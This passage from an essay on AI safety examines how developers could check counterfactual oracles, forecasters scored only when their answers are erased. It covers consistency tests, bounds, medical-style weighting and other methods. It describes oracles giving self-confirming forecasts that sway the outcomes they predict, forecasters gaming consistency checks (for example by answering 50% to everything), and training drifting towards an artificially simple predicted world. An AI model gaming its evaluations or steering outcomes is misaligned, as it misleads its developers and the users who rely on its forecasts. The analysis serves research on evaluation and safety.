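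Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied in defence of counterfactuals and discussed Dawid's two example questions, which are whether aspirin will help a headache and whether aspirin was the reason a headache went away. The same distinction applies to an oracle that warns banks of trouble. If 20% of banks fail when their warning is erased and 10% fail when they read it, random erasures show that warnings reduce failures by 10 percentage points.

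The failure rates do not determine the chance that a particular bank that read its warning and survived would have failed without it. If warnings never cause a failure, they saved 10% of all banks, and that chance is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If warnings instead saved 20% of banks and ruined a different 10%, the failure rates would be the same, but the chance would be 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. More erasures of the same kind would not show which case is true, because no bank both reads its warning and misses it.

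Pearl thought even this kind of question has testable content. If aspirin has worked for some people once, researchers can check whether it is more likely than average to work for them next time, provided the people haven't changed. Pearl compared counterfactuals to Ohm's law, which gives the voltage for currents that nobody has yet applied. He considered Dawid's warning either empty or self-contradictory, because a conclusion's dependence on a false assumption does no harm if the conclusion has no practical consequences, and any consequences it does have can be used as a test.

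An oracle without erasures is a difficult case for the second half of that argument. Company 20 makes 7.8 if the oracle publishes a forecast of 6 and 9.6 if it publishes 9, so the choice of forecast has a real consequence. But neither result shows what the company would have made without a forecast. Pearl could fairly reply that the forecast is still testable, just as a law about electric current is testable at a current nobody has applied. That test would require an erasure, though, so users would have to go without a forecast to get the reassurance.

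Dawid's position is more compatible with counterfactual oracles than the paper's title suggests, because an oracle is usually asked about the effect of an action, namely what will happen if the system hides an answer. The difficulty comes from a principle that Dawid calls Jeffreys's law, which in the version Pearl quotes says that models that no observation can distinguish "should lead to indistinguishable inference". Theories A and B violate this at an erasure rate of zero, because no observation can then distinguish them and yet they lead to different forecasts. Pearl interprets the principle as a limit on which questions the available data can answer. On either reading, developers without erasures would have no basis for publishing a single number, and could at most report the range allowed by the theories consistent with the data.

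Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, presents causal inference as "assisted decision-making", in which people use outside data to help make their own decision and have to justify the link they assume between the data and the decision. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, considers this approach compatible in many respects with causal graphs. Richardson and Robins, who also commented on Dawid's work, use a model that keeps potential outcomes but does not impose "cross-world" assumptions about how one unit's outcomes under different treatments are related. An oracle's ordinary forecasts don't need such assumptions either, but the question about the surviving bank does.

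### Paying for forecasts about options nobody chose

Decision markets have the same problem. Chen and colleagues proved that experts have a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being selected. Dividing each score by that chance can make individual payments very large. In the earlier example of a manager choosing between two software developers, the manager might hire developer A with a probability of only 1 in 1,000. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time, and an expert believes the correct figure is 70%. Under the squared-error rule, changing the forecast to 70% improves the score by 0.07 if A finishes on time and worsens it by 0.13 if A doesn't. Dividing by 1/1,000 turns these into a gain of 70 or a loss of 130 if the manager hires A. Before the random draw that decides whom to hire, the expert's expected gain is 0.01. If the manager will never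 hire A, the forecast can't be scored, so there is no payment to scale.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must sometimes take an action that the experts consider worse. Erasure has the same kind of drawback. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that experts don't need to know the probabilities as long as they trust that every option has some chance. Likewise, an oracle doesn't need an accurate estimate of its erasure rate, but it must assign erasure a probability above zero.

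One way to avoid choosing at random is to ask experts which action to take. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, studies such recommendations alongside ordinary forecasts. The decision maker could reward the experts according to how the recommended action turns out. Rewarding an oracle this way would restore the incentive to influence events that the design was meant to remove.

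*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* instead has experts forecast a substitute for the outcome. For company 20, the substitute might be the orders it has received by the morning before publication, which developers can count whether or not anybody later reads the forecast. This count would reveal whether the oracle misjudged the company's business, but not whether it misjudged how investors behave without a forecast, because the count ends before investors have to act without one.

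### Consistency tests

Developers can find some errors without knowing any outcomes, by checking whether an oracle's answers are consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

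They applied such tests to chess positions, future events and legal decisions. The legal case resembles an oracle's, because nobody can check whether a jailed suspect would have committed another crime if released. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board in a way that didn't affect the game. A deliberate search for such failures found up to nine times as many as random testing.

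An oracle would fail this kind of test if it gave company 20 a 40% chance of making at least 5 after an erasure and a 50% chance of making at least 8.

Consistency is also some evidence of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of consistency check on a range of language models and compared the results with the models' errors on resolved questions. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Other checks were less informative. A check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited set of forecasters, and they attribute part of the correlation to better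 models being better at both consistency and forecasting.

Unfortunately, the conditional check becomes useless when there are no erasures. For an erasure E and some event Q, it requires

F(E) × F(Q | E) = F(E and Q)

where F is the oracle's probability. If erasures never happen, this says that zero times F(Q | E) equals zero, which is true whatever the oracle says about Q.

Another check is whether the overall probability of an event equals the weighted average of its probabilities with and without an erasure. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run if people read the forecast, and one forecast in 10,000 is erased. The overall chance of a run is then 10.004% if the chance after an erasure is 50%, and 10.008% if it is 90%. Paleka and colleagues' threshold for a violation is equivalent to giving two opposite events a total probability of 110%, so the difference of 0.004 percentage points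 is far too small to count as one.

A more basic limitation is that answers can be consistent with each other and still describe the wrong world. An oracle could give the self-confirming forecast for each of the 26 companies, which is 1.75 times the erased profit. It would answer 10.5 for company 20, 43.75 for the first company and 568.75 for all 26 combined. These forecasts rank the companies correctly and add up to the total, so the oracle would pass consistency tests even though it makes exactly the error that the design is meant to prevent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends consistency checks for several weaknesses in how researchers evaluate forecasters, but treats the influence of published forecasts on markets as a separate risk.

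### Training a forecaster to be consistent

Consistency becomes weaker evidence once developers train for it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) warns that forecasters can game consistency tests. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes three of their ten checks. They also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove inconsistencies. This made it more consistent on the checks it was adjusted for, but didn't reliably improve its consistency on the others or its accuracy.

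In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) explain why repairing inconsistent forecasts can introduce errors. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest correction changes both figures to 45%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, this makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right. In their experiments, a language model without special training removed every inconsistency they measured but increased the squared error by 4%.

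A small model trained to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them gave much better results. It reduced squared error by 9.3% and the measured inconsistencies by 82–90%. Without the reasoning, it reduced squared error by only 2.7%.

This is the most encouraging result so far for combining consistency with accuracy, but it doesn't remove the need for erasures. About a third of the weight in the training objective was on accuracy for questions with known outcomes. If an oracle's answers are never erased, its developers have no known outcomes for the world in which an answer is erased. If they used outcomes from read answers instead, they would be training the oracle to predict what happens when its answers are read.

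### Judging the explanation instead of the outcome

Another approach is to examine how a model reaches its answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. These questions have no single correct answer, so they graded the explanations. A language model broke each explanation down into causes and effects and checked whether the text supported each link. It also scored the explanation against criteria written for that question, such as whether it kept to the premise. The best of the six models they tested, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6%.

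This kind of grading would expose an oracle whose explanation contradicted its premise by saying that company 20 would do well because the forecast would reassure investors. But the score for causal links does not measure whether they hold in the real world, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An oracle could explain that investors become cautious without a forecast, put in less money and leave the company with a profit of 3. Each step follows from the one before, but the correct profit is 6. The explanation might also not reflect how the oracle produced its number.

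A simpler check is to ask a language model whether a forecast looks reasonable. In *The Forecast Critic* (2025), the forecasts that models flagged as unreasonable were much less accurate on average, but every model also accepted some very inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 91.1% of the forecasts, while the stricter Claude 4.0 Opus accepted 60.7%. If company 20 had made between 4 and 12 in recent years, a model would probably reject a forecast of 60 but would have little basis for rating 6 above 10.5.

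### Accuracy under similar conditions

In an online discussion about counterfactuals, two people agreed that there was about a 10% chance that somebody else would have killed President Kennedy if Lee Harvey Oswald had not. One had considered proposing a bet but didn't know how they would settle it. Others suggested building a model from the history of assassination attempts and accepting its answer. The model could be tested against real attempts, but its answer about Kennedy would have to be taken on trust.

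An oracle's developers could similarly test its forecasts for companies whose usual analyst had failed to publish a report, or for weeks when a strike had closed the financial newspapers. This would expose an oracle that consistently exaggerated the effect of silence.

Testing the oracle on companies that lost an analyst's report would not expose an error specific to the oracle's own silence. Suppose the oracle is right about 1,000 such companies, including company 20, which made 6. Investors barely noticed the missing report because they had other forecasts to read. But after years of relying on the oracle, company 20 would make only 3 without the oracle's forecast. If the oracle answered 6, it would be predicting twice the correct figure, despite its 1,000 successes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns more generally that good test results are hard to extrapolate to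 real forecasting.

Researchers who forecast sequences of data have the same difficulty. According to *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026), earlier studies tested counterfactual forecasts only on artificial data or on conditions that occurred. The paper proposes measuring how well a forecast fits both the past data and a written description of the imagined condition. An oracle might pass such a test by predicting profits slightly below company 20's recent ones, whatever effect silence would really have.

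Developers could also change the question to one they can check. Hudson and Treutlein suggest having the oracle predict what would happen if it were replaced by a much simpler oracle that always gave a fixed set of probabilities. In the toy problem, the simpler oracle might forecast 12.5 for every company. Company 20 would then make 4.2 + 0.6 × 12.5 = 11.7. Developers could estimate this from cases where the real oracle's answers were read, if the published forecasts varied enough, but they couldn't estimate the effect of silence this way. The fixed forecast doesn't depend on what the real oracle says, so there is no self-confirming loop. The disadvantage is that few users would want to know what a company makes after its investors read a badly inflated forecast. A more sensible fixed forecast would give a more useful answer, but somebody would have to choose it without letting the oracle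 influence the choice.

### Bounds

If the data are consistent with several answers, developers can report the whole range and reject any forecast outside it. Suppose they know from read answers that company 20 makes 4.2 after a forecast of 0 and 7.8 after a forecast of 6. They might assume that erasing the answer is at least as good for the company as a forecast of 0 and no better than a forecast of 6. The company's profit after an erasure must then be between 4.2 and 7.8, so developers can reject the self-confirming answer of 10.5 without erasing any answers.

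An answer of 7.5 would pass, although it is 1.5 too high. The assumptions could also be wrong. If people depended on the oracle so heavily that company 20 would make 3 after an erasure, the developers would reject the correct answer of 3 and accept 6. With more read answers, the developers would be surer of the two limits, but they still would not know whether the result after an erasure lies between those limits.

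Researchers use similar bounds in medical trials in which some patients don't follow instructions. Pearl mentions that Dawid accepted bounds of this kind, even though the calculation behind them involves imaginary patients with fixed responses. An oracle's developers could use the same idea if they couldn't hide answers but could ask a random group of companies not to open them. Suppose 60% comply, and half of those meet their profit targets. The other 40% open the forecast anyway, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. Between 30% and 70% of the group would therefore have met their targets if none had opened the forecast. An oracle that predicted 80% would be wrong, provided the request had no effect on profits, but one that predicted 65% would pass even if the true figure were 35%.

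### Patients who did not receive the treatment

Doctors often want to predict how a patient would do without treatment, but the patients at highest risk are usually the ones who get treated. Medical statisticians can still check these predictions against what happened to untreated patients, if they give more weight to those who resemble patients who rarely go untreated. The table shows an invented example.

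| Group | Patients | Untreated | Complications among the untreated | Weight of each untreated patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Low risk | 100 | 80 | 8 | 1.25 |

Of the 100 untreated patients, 18 have complications, so the unweighted estimate of the untreated risk is 18%. The weighted estimate is (10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25) / 200, or 30%. A model that predicted an average untreated risk of 18% would look accurate in the raw data, but it would be 12 percentage points too low by the weighted estimate.

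The method fails if doctors act on something that isn't in the records. Suppose that in the high-risk group they treat only the 80 patients who look frail, whose risk without treatment would have been 60%. The true untreated risk in the group is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. A model that predicts 50% would pass the check, because that was the rate among the 20 patients left untreated.

For an oracle, the closest equivalent to an untreated patient is a published forecast that nobody happened to open. Giving more weight to unread forecasts of the kinds people usually read would expose an oracle that was accurate only about obscure companies. But investors might ignore a forecast because they have already heard that the company is in trouble. An oracle could then be right about the ignored companies and much too pessimistic about similar ones that investors still follow. And if people read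 every forecast about large banks, there are no unread ones to weight, so the check fails for lack of overlap.

### Drift towards worlds that are easy to predict

Nobody can verify what happens in an imagined world, so training may leave an oracle's errors about the erasure world uncorrected. Hudson and Treutlein worry that training might also push the oracle towards a version of that world that is less accurate but easier to predict.

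If the oracle is scored only after erasures and there are none, every answer scores zero and training doesn't push the oracle in any direction. The danger arises when developers try to replace the missing scores. Suppose they let the oracle simulate the world in which its answer is erased, then score its answers against the simulated profits. In a realistic simulation, company 20's profit averages 6 with a variance of 4, so even the best answer has an average squared error of 4. In another simulation, the authorities suspend trading whenever a forecast is missing and the company always makes exactly 5, so the best answer has no error. If training can alter the simulation as well as the answer, it will favour the simulation with suspended trading because the error there is lower.

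A few real erasures might not be enough to prevent this. Suppose the developers use real profits for erased answers and simulated profits for the rest. Moving from the realistic simulation to the suspended market reduces the error by 4 on each simulated question. It increases the error by 1 on each erased question, because the oracle now answers 5 instead of 6. The change lowers the total error if 4(1 − ε) > ε, which is true at any erasure rate below 80%. Training only on the real profits removes the pressure, but it also removes the extra data the simulation was meant to supply.

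Training for consistency could have a similar effect, since it is easier to give consistent answers about a simple world than a complicated one. Broad knowledge of real markets would limit the drift, because a model that has learned how stock exchanges work should assign a low probability to a sudden suspension. This knowledge would do less to prevent drift in details the training data leave open, such as how investors react when this particular oracle is silent.

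Hudson and Treutlein offer no experiment showing such drift. They associate it with oracles that understand the real world but aim to predict a different one. In their view, an oracle that didn't know it existed would have no such incentive, because it would believe it was predicting the real world. But removing that knowledge reliably is hard and might make the oracle less capable.

Developers could look for signs of drift by comparing how certain the oracle is about the worlds with and without its forecast. If it gives company 20's profit a variance of 4 when people read the forecast and almost none when the forecast is erased, it may have settled on an artificially simple erasure world. This comparison isn't conclusive, since markets might really be calmer without forecasts. But if the oracle is certain that the profit will be 5 when the forecast is erased, any other profit after a single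 erasure would prove it wrong.
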